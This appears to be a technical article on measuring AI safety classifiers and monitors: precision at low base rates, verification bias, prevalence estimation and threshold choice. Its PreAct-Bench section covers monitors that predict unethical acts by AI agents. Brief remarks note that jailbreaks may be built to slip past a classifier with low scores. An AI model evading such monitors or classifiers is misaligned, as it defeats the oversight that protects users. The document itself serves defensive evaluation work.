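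Raising sensitivity barely improves precision. If the classifier caught every unsafe response in the operator's traffic, precision would rise from 8.3% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15.3%. For half the flags to be correct, p·S must equal (1 − p)·F. At a base rate of 0.01%, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 safe responses, while the example classifier's rate is 111 times as high.

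The 8.3% forecast is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends on 10 false alarms among 1,000 safe test responses. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Across that range, precision would be 98% to 99.4% on the balanced set but 5% to 15% on the operator's traffic.

### Why a high negative predictive value proves little

On the operator's traffic, the classifier leaves 989,110 responses unflagged, and 100 of them are unsafe, so its negative predictive value is 99.99%. But because 99.9% of all the responses are safe, a classifier that never flagged anything or flagged at random would score 99.9%. A classifier that missed half of the unsafe responses would score 99.95%.

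The share of unflagged responses that are unsafe is more informative. Screening reduces it from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900, roughly the tenfold reduction expected from a 10% miss rate. The 100 unsafe responses it misses each day still reach users.

### How rare unsafe outputs are

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It calls these initial estimates that may change materially. At these rates, a detector with the example classifier's error rates would have a precision of 0.9% for the first category and 4.3% for the second. OpenAI explains in a footnote that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may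 flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The base rate also depends on whether you count messages or users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, seven times the share of messages that do. That doesn't make a flag on a user more reliable than a flag on a message, because false positives accumulate across a user's messages. If harmless users each send 50 messages a week and the classifier has an independent 1% chance of flagging each message, it will flag about 40% of those users at least once that week.

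These figures are for users' messages, and unsafe replies are probably rarer. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found 91% of the new model's responses compliant. If the 9% failure rate also held in ordinary use, unsafe replies to such messages would make up about 0.0045% of all replies, and the example classifier's precision on them would be 0.4%. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses.

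Datasets that researchers assemble can have much higher base rates. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained a guard model to judge prompts written in Taiwan. Their pool of 18,134 prompts is 7.18% unsafe, which they say reflects the natural distribution in conversations with AI. But of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, 633 were generated by a language model, 621 came from an online bulletin board, and only 48 came from users of a chat assistant. The researchers found those 48 by automatically scoring 21,012 distinct prompts and having people label 930 of them. That implies a base rate of about 0.23%, or somewhat more if the automatic scoring missed some unsafe prompts.

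TWGuard had 99.2% precision and 94.0% recall on 665 test prompts, 20% of which were unsafe. This implies 125 correct flags, and one false alarm among the 532 safe prompts. With the same error rates, precision would be 97.5% at a base rate of 7.18% but only 53% at 0.23%. One false alarm is too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably, so precision at the 0.23% base rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 98%.

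### Scores that change with the test mix

The table shows how far the example classifier's accuracy and F1 move along with its precision when only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 10% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 8.3% | 15.1% |

As unsafe responses become rarer, precision and F1 fall sharply, while accuracy rises because it increasingly reflects performance on safe responses. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows the share of unsafe items in the test set.

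Averaging F1 over several benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks guard models by their average F1 on three sets of prompts. About 7% of the prompts in one set, ToxicChat, are toxic, while about 44% of those in another, XSTest, are unsafe (200 of 450). The three scores have equal weight so that ToxicChat, the largest set, doesn't dominate, but an average over sets with such different shares of unsafe prompts doesn't correspond to any real traffic.

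Suppose a second classifier has 85% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Its F1, averaged over two sets with the same proportions of safe and unsafe examples as ToxicChat and XSTest, would be 91.5%, almost the same as the example classifier's 91.3%. On the operator's traffic, 46% of its flags would be right, compared with 8.3% for the example classifier. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity, which an operator can use to calculate precision at any base rate.

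In a similar case from the TWGuard experiments, a version trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts had an F1 of 96.2%, against 96.5% for the main version, but raised five false alarms instead of one. If those rates held at a base rate of 0.23%, its precision would be 19%, against 53% for the main version. The difference in false alarms may be due to chance, but even a real difference of that size would barely change F1.

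Changing the definition of "unsafe" also changes the share of items that count as unsafe. When Harsh and colleagues raised the cut-off for the toxicity score behind many of their labels from 0.3 to 0.7, the unsafe share of their benchmark fell from 90.6% to 24.5%. Qwen Guard flagged the same 67% of items at every cut-off they tried, but its precision fell from 96.5% to 33.8% and its F1 from 81.9% to 49.4%.

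The change in the mix of safe and unsafe items accounts for most of the fall in precision. If Qwen Guard's recall and false-positive rate had stayed at their values for the lowest cut-off, precision would have fallen to about 48%. The rest came from mildly toxic items that the classifier flagged and the stricter definition counted as safe. Harsh and colleagues justify their default cut-off of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their table it peaks at 0.4 for all five models. F1 would be a poor guide anyway, because each cut-off produces a different mix.

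### Reporting precision at a stated base rate

A benchmark can keep its balanced test set, which is efficient for measuring both error rates, and use the formula to report precision at a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this for monitors that try to predict misconduct by AI agents. It contains 1,000 paired sequences of actions. In each pair, one sequence is ethical and the other leads to an unethical act. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must judge whether the sequence is leading to such an act. Besides F1 on the balanced data, the benchmark reports the miss rate and the precision the monitor would have if 8% of sequences were unethical.

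| Monitor | F1, balanced set | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | F1 at 8% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 83.9% | 13.9% | 34.9% | about 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 30.8% | 100% | about 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 72.7% | 31.8% | 44.5% | about 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 62.7% | 44.5% | 82.8% | about 66% |

Gemma does better than GPT-5.4 on the balanced set, but at 8% about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The benchmark's conclusion that letting models reason makes them worse monitors also depends on the mix. Reasoning lowers Qwen3-8B's F1 on the balanced set but raises it at 8%, because the fall in false alarms outweighs the extra misses. (For the larger Qwen3-30B, reasoning lowers F1 at both base rates.)

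A monitor can score well on balanced F1 without distinguishing safe outputs from unsafe ones. Flagging everything on a balanced set gives perfect recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7%. Two small models in *PreAct-Bench* average exactly 66.7%, ahead of GPT-4o at 61.3%. At a base rate of 8%, a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 8%.

None of the seven monitors in the main comparison met the benchmark's standard for being informative, which requires a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70% at an 8% base rate. But the 8% comes from studies of malicious user requests, and the researchers acknowledge it is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. If the true base rate were 0.1%, Gemma's precision would be about 0.6%. GPT-5.4 had perfect precision, but even if it raised no false alarms on 1,000 ethical sequences, its true false-positive rate could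 be as high as 0.4%. Its precision at a 0.1% base rate could then be as low as about 15%.

### Whether the error rates carry over

These calculations use the error rates from the test set at every base rate. This is correct if the mix of items within the safe and unsafe classes stays the same as the base rate changes. But sensitivity and specificity are averages over easy and hard items, so they change when the proportions of those items change.

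In the example test set, the classifier flagged 9 of the 100 borderline safe responses, which had split the expert panel, but only 1 of the other 900. Real traffic is mostly recipes, computer code and homework, so suppose only 1% of its safe responses are borderline. The false-positive rate would then be 0.2% rather than 1%, and precision on the operator's traffic would be 31% rather than 8.3%. Sensitivity also depends on the share of borderline responses. The classifier caught 96% of the undisputed unsafe responses and 56% of the borderline ones, so if half of the unsafe traffic were borderline, it would catch 76% overall.

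In Harsh and colleagues' comparison, Qwen Guard's recall ranged from 55% on one dataset to 100% on another, and from 73% for threats to 98% for violence. Its overall recall of 84% mainly reflects one collection of toxic text, RealToxicityPrompts, which supplied 73% of the unsafe items. An operator mostly worried about threats should expect recall closer to the 73% measured for that category.

Hand-picked hard cases usually make a classifier look worse than it would on ordinary traffic. XSTest's 250 safe prompts, for example, contain words that people associate with dangerous requests, so the test is useful for finding what triggers false alarms but overstates how often they occur. OpenAI similarly warns that the error rates from its tests of model responses do not represent average production traffic. Easy cases have the opposite effect. Chu and colleagues tested TWGuard on safe prompts chosen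 from those with low automated toxicity scores, so it may raise more false alarms on real prompts than it did in the test.

The mix of items often changes along with the base rate. If a new jailbreak spreads online, unsafe responses become more common, and many of them will come from an attack designed to get past the classifier. Precision calculated from the old sensitivity would then be too high.

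### Refusal rates on real traffic

An operator can find an upper limit on the classifier's false-positive rate without labeling any outputs, by running it on real traffic and counting how often it flags something. The flag rate is p·S + (1 − p)·F, where p is the share of outputs that are unsafe, S is the classifier's sensitivity and F is its false-positive rate. False alarms can't outnumber flags, so when nearly all the traffic is safe, the flag rate is an upper limit on F.

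Anthropic has published such figures for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models. According to Anthropic's announcement of the first generation, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the second generation flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. During this period, the classifier ran in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without blocking it.

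Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The first is an increase over the refusals Claude would have made anyway, and the second is the share of all queries flagged, including any Claude would have refused anyway. The technical paper reports that a rebuilt system of the earlier type refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system's rate is about 32% lower than that. Refusal rates also depend on the policy and the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first generation, reports a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic for an improved version that enforced the rules used in its adversarial testing.

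The 0.05% figure is still strong evidence that false alarms are rare. At most about one harmless query in 2,000 was flagged, compared with one in 100 for the example classifier. Anthropic calls the figure the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the rate for all queries, so the rate on harmless ones would be lower if some of the flags were correct.

The flag rate doesn't show how many flags were correct or how many unsafe exchanges the classifier missed. A classifier that flagged 0.05% of queries at random would have the same flag rate. Anthropic tested resistance to attack separately, and its testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That shows the system is hard to break, but not what share of unsafe exchanges it catches in ordinary traffic.

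Suppose the sensitivity on that traffic were 90%. Precision would still depend almost entirely on the base rate:

| Base rate | Unsafe per million queries | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 491 | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 410 | 18% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

All three rows have 500 flags per million queries. Experts could tell the rows apart by labelling a random sample of the flags, which would measure precision directly. Estimating how many unsafe exchanges the classifier missed is harder, because they are scattered among the other 999,500 queries.

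## Estimating how often unsafe outputs occur and how many are missed

An operator can measure precision by having reviewers read the flagged responses, but that doesn't show how many unsafe responses the classifier missed. Suppose reviewers read all 10,890 responses that the example classifier flags in a day and correctly find that 900 are unsafe. Sensitivity is 900 divided by all the unsafe responses in the traffic, including any among the 989,110 that nobody read. The true total is 1,000, so the classifier missed 100, but the reviewers would have found the same 900 if it had missed 10 or 10,000.

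### Verification bias

Medical studies have the same problem when doctors give the definitive examination mainly to patients who test positive. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. A researcher who counts only the biopsied patients gets a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%.

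The researchers Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for this bias that applies the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each group to everyone in that group. Two-thirds of 100 is 67 and one-eighth of 400 is 50, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that their authors hadn't recognized.

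The correction assumes that only the scan result influences who has a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients who had a suspicious lump, the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would have cancer more often than the other 360. An operator would make the same mistake by using unflagged responses that users complained about, because these are probably unsafe far more often than other unflagged responses. But an operator can avoid the problem by choosing unflagged responses at random, which a doctor can't do with biopsies.

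### Sampling flagged and unflagged traffic

The operator divides the day's traffic into flagged and unflagged responses and draws a random sample from each. Reviewers label both samples without knowing which group a response came from. The operator then weights the results by group, as in the audit of reference labels. One day's review might look like this:

| | Responses | Reviewed | Found unsafe | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
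|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 1,089 | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Unflagged | 989,110 | 5,000 | 0 | 197.8 | 0 |

The table, taken at face value, shows a sensitivity of 100%. But only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged responses are unsafe, so a sample of 5,000 contains 0.5 unsafe responses on average. About 60% of such samples contain none. About 30% contain one, which scales up to an estimated 198 misses and a sensitivity of 82%. With two, the estimated sensitivity falls to 69%. No sample of this size can give an estimate close to the true 90%.

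An operator who finds no unsafe responses can still calculate how many there might be. If a share m of the unflagged responses is unsafe, the probability that n random ones are all safe is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of m that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When m is small, ln(1 − m) is almost exactly −m, so m is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who report operations without complications.

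With 5,000 reviewed responses, the limit is 0.06%, or about 593 misses a day. If the classifier caught 900 and missed 593, its sensitivity would be 60%. The review is therefore compatible with any sensitivity from 60% to 100%, and allowing for chance in the flagged sample would widen that range.

Published medical results can depend on a single false negative. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study found no false negatives, so it reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculated that one false negative would have lowered this to 70%.

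A much larger sample would give a more precise estimate, but reviewers would have to read about 247,000 unflagged responses to find 25 unsafe ones, which would take over 4,000 hours at a minute each. With that sample, the number of misses could be anywhere from about 65 to 148 a day, which puts sensitivity between 86% and 93%.

### Sampling more heavily just below the threshold

Most misses probably score just below the threshold, so the operator can look there first. Suppose 20,000 unflagged responses fall in a band just under the threshold and 80 of them are unsafe. The other 969,110 unflagged responses contain 20 more. If reviewers read 2,500 from each group, they will find about 10 unsafe responses in the band. They read one in eight of the responses there, so they estimate that the band contains 80 unsafe responses. They will probably find none in the other group, which makes the estimated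 sensitivity 900/980, or 92%.

With the same 5,000 reviews, this reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 140 to about 90. Most of the remaining error comes from the low-scoring group. In about 1 sample in 20, the reviewers draw one of that group's 20 unsafe responses, which adds 388 to the estimate.

The estimate of 92% assumes that low-scoring responses are almost all safe, and the review provides less evidence of this than before. Finding no unsafe responses among 2,500 allows for as many as 1,163 in the low-scoring group, about twice the limit that the evenly spread sample gave for all unflagged traffic. It doesn't help to assume only that unsafe responses are no more common in the low-scoring group than in the band, because at the band's rate of 0.4%, the group's 969,110 responses could include almost 3,900 unsafe ones. The assumption is also doubtful for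 deliberate attacks, since an attacker who has found a way past the classifier may get a very low score.

AUROC estimates can vary more when reviewers neglect low scores, even if they review more cases overall. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients with a true AUROC of 0.75. When 60% of patients had the definitive examination, but very few of the lowest-scoring 40% did, the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.55 to 0.82. When only 10% had the examination, but they were spread fairly evenly over the scores, the range was 0.68 to 0.82.

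An operator can also run a second, different classifier on the unflagged traffic and sample heavily from what it flags. The operator then needs a separate weight for each combination of the two classifiers' results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension of the Begg and Greenes method that does this for three screening tests. The operator still needs to randomly sample the responses that neither classifier flags, because both may miss the same attack.

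### When reviewers raise false alarms

The example so far assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. Now suppose they recognize every unsafe response but wrongly mark 0.5% of the safe ones as unsafe, a specificity of 99.5%. They will make about 25 such errors among 5,000 unflagged responses, and each error counts as 198 responses. The operator will therefore estimate roughly 4,900 misses that don't exist, in addition to the 100 that do, and the classifier's estimated sensitivity will be about 16%.

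To keep these phantom misses below 10 a day, the reviewers could make no more than one error in about 99,000 safe responses. Nobody reviews that accurately, but a second reviewer can check every response that the first marks as unsafe. If the second reviewer has the same specificity and errs independently, they would be expected to repeat only 0.5% of the 25 errors, which lowers the expected number of phantom misses to about 25 a day. This adds little work because the second reviewer reads about 25 responses instead of 5,000.

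The second check loses some real misses. If each reviewer recognizes 95% of unsafe responses, both recognize only about 90%. The operator can measure this loss by giving the reviewers some responses that a panel has already found unsafe.

The reviewers' errors also need to be independent. If half of the first reviewer's errors come from an ambiguous sentence in the policy that the second reviewer reads the same way, about 12 of the 25 errors remain after the second review, and the estimate still includes almost 2,500 misses that did not occur. As in a label audit, the operator should hide the first label from the second reviewer and mix in responses that the first reviewer judged safe. A panel should discuss any response that both reviewers label unsafe, because one response changes the estimate by 198.

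This is safer than the discrepant resolution that the FDA advised against, as long as the operator applies the same rule to the flagged sample. Under that rule, the first reviewer's label determines whether a response gets a second review, whether or not the classifier agrees.

### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An operator may want to know the base rate without reviewing thousands of responses every day. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a correction. With q as the flag rate, and p, S and F again standing for the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate:

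q = p·S + (1 − p)·F

Subtracting F from both sides gives q − F = p·(S − F), so:

p = (q − F) / (S − F)

The example classifier flags 1.089% of traffic, almost 11 times the true base rate. With S at 90% and F at 1%, the formula gives 0.089% / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is the true base rate.

The result is far more sensitive to F than to S:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated base rate |
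|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.01% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity is enough to double the estimated base rate or make it negative. No ordinary test set can measure specificity that precisely. With 1,000 safe responses, the standard error of the estimated base rate is about 0.35 percentage points, more than three times the true base rate. Estimating the base rate to within half its true value would take roughly 200,000 correctly labelled safe responses. If experts instead labelled 200,000 random responses from the traffic, they would find about 200 unsafe ones and could estimate the base rate to within about 14% without using the classifier.

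*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to HIV tests in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had given one false positive among 32 uninfected people, which put its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About 80% of the variance came from estimating specificity on those 32 people.

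A negative estimate arises either by chance or because the classifier's error rates on the traffic differ from those in the test. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, a paper on antibody tests, replaces negative estimates with zero. Zero is a possible rate, but an operator who publishes only the zero hides evidence that the error rates may be wrong. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible estimates as a reason to reject the assumed combination of sensitivity and specificity. They also stress that the error rates must hold in the population being studied, which is hard to ensure for a classifier tested on hand-picked responses.

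### Published prevalence figures

A company that publishes a prevalence figure based on a classifier's counts should say whether it corrected the counts or had people check the flags, and should give the classifier's error rates on similar traffic. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but does not report the detection system's sensitivity or specificity with that estimate. If the figure were an uncorrected count, a false-positive rate of 0.01% could produce it even if there were no real cases. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change figures for such rare events.

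Changes in the base rate over time are easier to estimate than the base rate itself. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, the change in the base rate equals the change in the flag rate divided by S − F, so an error in the estimate of F matters very little. But the flag rate understates the proportional change. If unsafe responses doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of the operator's traffic, the flag rate would rise only from 1.089% to 1.178%, an increase of about 8%. A new model that wrote slightly differently could raise the flag rate by that much through false alarms alone.

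### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes an operator needs only to show that a model's rate of unsafe responses is below some limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a test that combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set from a judge, a language model that marks responses as safe or unsafe. The test assumes that the rate of unsafe responses is at or above the limit, and passes the model only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption.

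Suppose at most 25% of a model's responses may be unsafe, and experts label 100 random responses, 20 of them unsafe. The judge flags 18 of the 20 unsafe responses and 4 of the 80 safe ones, so its estimated sensitivity is 90% and its estimated false-positive rate is 5%. If the model were exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.75, or 26.25%, of its responses. The operator then runs the judge on another 10,000 responses, and the model passes if the flag rate is far enough below 26.25%.

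How far below depends on the sample sizes. Let L be the limit, c the expected flag rate at the limit (here 26.25%), N the number of responses that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of unsafe and safe responses in the human-labelled set. S and F are now the judge's error rates. For a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the limit, the flag rate must be below:

c − 1.645 × √[c(1 − c)/N + L²·S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − L)²·F(1 − F)/m₀]

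The first term under the root accounts for random variation in the judge's flag rate, and the other two account for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. In the example, the cut-off is 22.1%, so the model passes if the judge flags 19% of the 10,000 responses. The human labels alone would not have been enough, because a test based only on them would require 17 or fewer unsafe responses out of 100.

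About 97% of the variance in this example comes from the 100 human labels, so adding more judge labels would barely help. If the operator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cut-off would rise to 25.5%. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the "Oracle Gap".

The guarantee is weaker than the researchers' abstract suggests. They claim to control false passes in finite samples, but their theorem limits the probability of a false pass to the chosen 5% plus error terms that shrink as the samples grow. These terms may be large when the human-labelled set contains few unsafe responses, and the researchers acknowledge that their approximation may be less precise when failures are rare. The formula also treats a judge as perfect if it makes no mistakes on a small set, even though a judge that catches 20 out of 20 unsafe responses could have a true sensitivity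 as low as 86%.

An unlucky sample can also make the test too lenient. In one of their examples, a hate-speech classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets, above the limit of 30%. Three samples put the judge's false-positive rate between 0% and 16%, but another sample, of 25 labelled tweets, put it at 53%. With so many false alarms expected, the judge's flag rate of about 45% looked low, and the test passed the classifier.

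### Results on SafeRLHF and toxicity data

Feng and colleagues ran 1,000 trials per condition on three datasets. One of them, SafeRLHF, contains human safety labels for responses from Alpaca-7B, an older open model, so the trials on it concerned the share of unsafe responses. The other two datasets are collections of toxic comments and hate speech, and the trials on them concerned how often a small language model misclassified the text. The results from those two therefore don't directly measure how often a model writes something toxic.

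False passes generally stayed near or below 5%. With a reliable judge, the test passed acceptable models considerably more often than human labels alone did, but with a poor judge it could do worse. The researchers derive the condition for it to do better, given large samples and a true failure rate p:

(S − F)² > [L²·S(1 − S)/p + (1 − L)²·F(1 − F)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

If the example classifier judged a model with a 15% failure rate and a 25% limit, the left side would be 0.79 and the right side 0.35, so the classifier would help. On the operator's traffic, with a failure rate of 0.1% and a limit of 0.2%, the right side would be about 10, so the operator would do better to ignore the classifier and test the human labels directly, unless the classifier's false-positive rate were below about 0.045%.

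### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same data differently and usually did better in these experiments. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled set and adjusts it according to how unusual that set looks to the judge:

estimate = H + λ·(J − J′)

H is the share of the human-labelled set that people marked unsafe, J′ is the share of the same set that the judge flagged, and J is the share of the large set that the judge flagged. The weight λ controls how much the judge's labels affect the estimate. In the earlier example, H is 20%, J′ is 22% and J is 19%. The judge flagged a larger share of the 100 human-labelled responses than of the large set, which suggests that unsafe responses are slightly overrepresented among those 100. With λ set to 1, as in the original method, the estimate is 17%.

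A later version, PPI++, sets λ to minimize the variance. Here λ would be about 0.79, giving an estimate of 17.6% with a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 4 points for the human labels alone. If the judge's flags were unrelated to the human labels, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay close to H, so a bad judge does little harm. The method doesn't need separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, but Feng and colleagues prefer to estimate them because these rates show what is wrong with a judge and help in choosing a better one.

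Neither method benefits much from the example classifier when unsafe responses are rare. On the operator's traffic, the best λ would reduce the variance by only about 7%, because most flags are false alarms. Setting λ to 1 would make the variance about ten times as large as with human labels alone. If reviewers checked 6,089 responses chosen at random from the traffic, the estimate of the 1,000 unsafe responses a day would have a standard error of about 405, or about 390 with PPI++. If they instead checked 1,089 of the flagged responses and 5,000 of the rest, the standard error would be about 165.

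## Choosing a threshold from costs, limits and review capacity

Once an operator has estimated the classifier's error rates and the base rate, the next step is to choose a threshold. Many guard models come with one built in, because a guard model that answers in words has a fixed decision threshold, as Chu and colleagues point out. If the model can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" and always outputs the more probable word, that threshold is 0.5.

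### One set of scores under several rules

Suppose the example classifier gives every response one of six scores. The table shows how many of the 2,000 test responses received each score, and the results of flagging every response at or above that score. The daily figures are for the usual 1,000,000 responses, including 1,000 unsafe ones.

| Score | Unsafe | Safe | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flags per day | Misses per day |
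|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 699 | 1 | 69.9% | 0.1% | 1,698 | 301 |
| 0.957 | 201 | 9 | 90.0% | 1.0% | 10,890 | 100 |
| 0.833 | 50 | 10 | 95.0% | 2.0% | 20,930 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 24 | 16 | 97.4% | 3.6% | 36,938 | 26 |
| 0.20 | 16 | 64 | 99.0% | 10.0% | 100,890 | 10 |
| 0.011 | 10 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The second row is the operating point used so far. Other common rules would move the threshold up or down.

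| Rule | Lowest score flagged |
|---|---|
| Flag at 0.5 or above | 0.60 |
| Highest F1 on the balanced test set | 0.60 |
| Highest F1 on the traffic | 0.999 |
| Highest Youden's index (sensitivity minus false-positive rate) | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate of at most 1% | 0.957 |
| Sensitivity of at least 95% | 0.833 |
| No unsafe test response missed | 0.011 |
| Lowest expected cost, if a miss costs 50 times a false alarm | 0.957 |
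| At most 5,000 flags a day | 0.999 |

A threshold of 0.5 is right if the scores are calibrated for the traffic and both kinds of error are equally harmful. *SEA-SafeguardBench* describes 0.5 as the usual choice but questions it because the F1 of two guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, peaked at a threshold of about 0.1. The F1 of a general-purpose model, Gemma 3 27B, hardly changed with the threshold, so an operator could do little to improve it by adjusting the threshold.

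Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 assumes that the test set has the same mix of safe and unsafe outputs as the traffic. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) used the threshold with the best average F1 on its training sets for a filter that covers Arabic and English. In the example, this rule gives a threshold of 0.60 on the balanced set and 0.999 on the traffic, and the lower threshold produces more than twenty times as many flags.

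Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (*Beyond Red-Teaming*, 2026) used two rules to set thresholds for classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. One used Youden's index. The other set the threshold at the lowest score of any harmful item in the evaluation set, so that the classifier caught all of them. The second rule lets a single odd or mislabelled item determine the threshold, and it may still miss harmful items in new data. In the example, ten unsafe responses score 0.011, so this rule would flag all the traffic.

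A limit on the false-positive rate protects users but does not limit misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses this kind of rule to compare classifiers fairly, setting each threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A minimum sensitivity limits misses but allows any number of false alarms.

Under a review quota, a team sets the threshold to produce only as many flags as staff can read. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate and sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day.

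Suppose the operator's staff can read 5,000 responses a day. If they read all 1,698 that score 0.999 and a random 3,302 of the 9,192 that score 0.957, they catch about 771 of the 1,000 unsafe responses. About 2.2% of the responses at 0.957 are unsafe, so another reviewer who read 500 a day would find about 11 more unsafe responses a day. The operator can use that estimate to help decide whether to hire one.

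The weakness of a quota is that it stays the same however much unsafe material arrives. If unsafe responses became ten times as common and the classifier scored them as before, 7,980 responses a day would score 0.999. The staff would have time to review only 5,000 of them, and would catch 44% of unsafe responses instead of 77%.

### The cost rule

The cost rule starts from the harm that each kind of error does. Let q be the probability that a response is unsafe, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm. Flagging the response has an expected cost of (1 − q)·A, because the flag is a mistake if the response is safe. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of q·M. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

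q·M > (1 − q)·A, or q > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is a 1/51 probability of being unsafe, or about 2%. The operator should then flag even a response that is 97% likely to be safe.

On the operator's traffic, 2.2% of responses that score 0.957 are unsafe, just above the cut-off, but only 0.5% of those that score 0.833 are unsafe, so the threshold should be 0.957. The total daily costs support the same threshold. With a false alarm as the unit, misses and false alarms together cost 14,990 at 0.957, compared with 16,049 at 0.999 and 22,480 at 0.833.

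The cut-off applies to the share of unsafe responses at the lowest flagged score. Precision, which is 8.3% at this threshold, averages over all the flags. An operator who lowered the threshold until precision fell to 2% would flag far too much, because most of the lowest-scoring flagged responses would have well under a 2% chance of being unsafe.

The rule works only if the scores separate safe items from unsafe ones. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested a similar break-even rule for deciding when an automatic classifier should defer. In seven setups that used prompted language models, the rule deferred every ticket because the models' confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Deferring every ticket avoided mistakes but made the classifiers useless.

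### Cost ratios hidden in other rules

Youden's index seems to treat the two errors equally, but it implies a particular cost ratio. With p, S and F again standing for the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate, the expected cost per response is:

p·(1 − S)·M + (1 − p)·F·A

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing p·M·S − (1 − p)·A·F. Youden's index is S − F, so it gives the cheapest threshold if p·M equals (1 − p)·A, which means that:

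M / A = (1 − p) / p

Youden's index weights a miss the same as a false alarm when the base rate is 50%, but 999 times as heavily when it is 0.1%. At the lower rate, an operator who uses the index to set the threshold accepts up to 999 extra false alarms to prevent one miss, probably without considering whether that is worthwhile. In the example, this threshold produces 36,938 flags a day.

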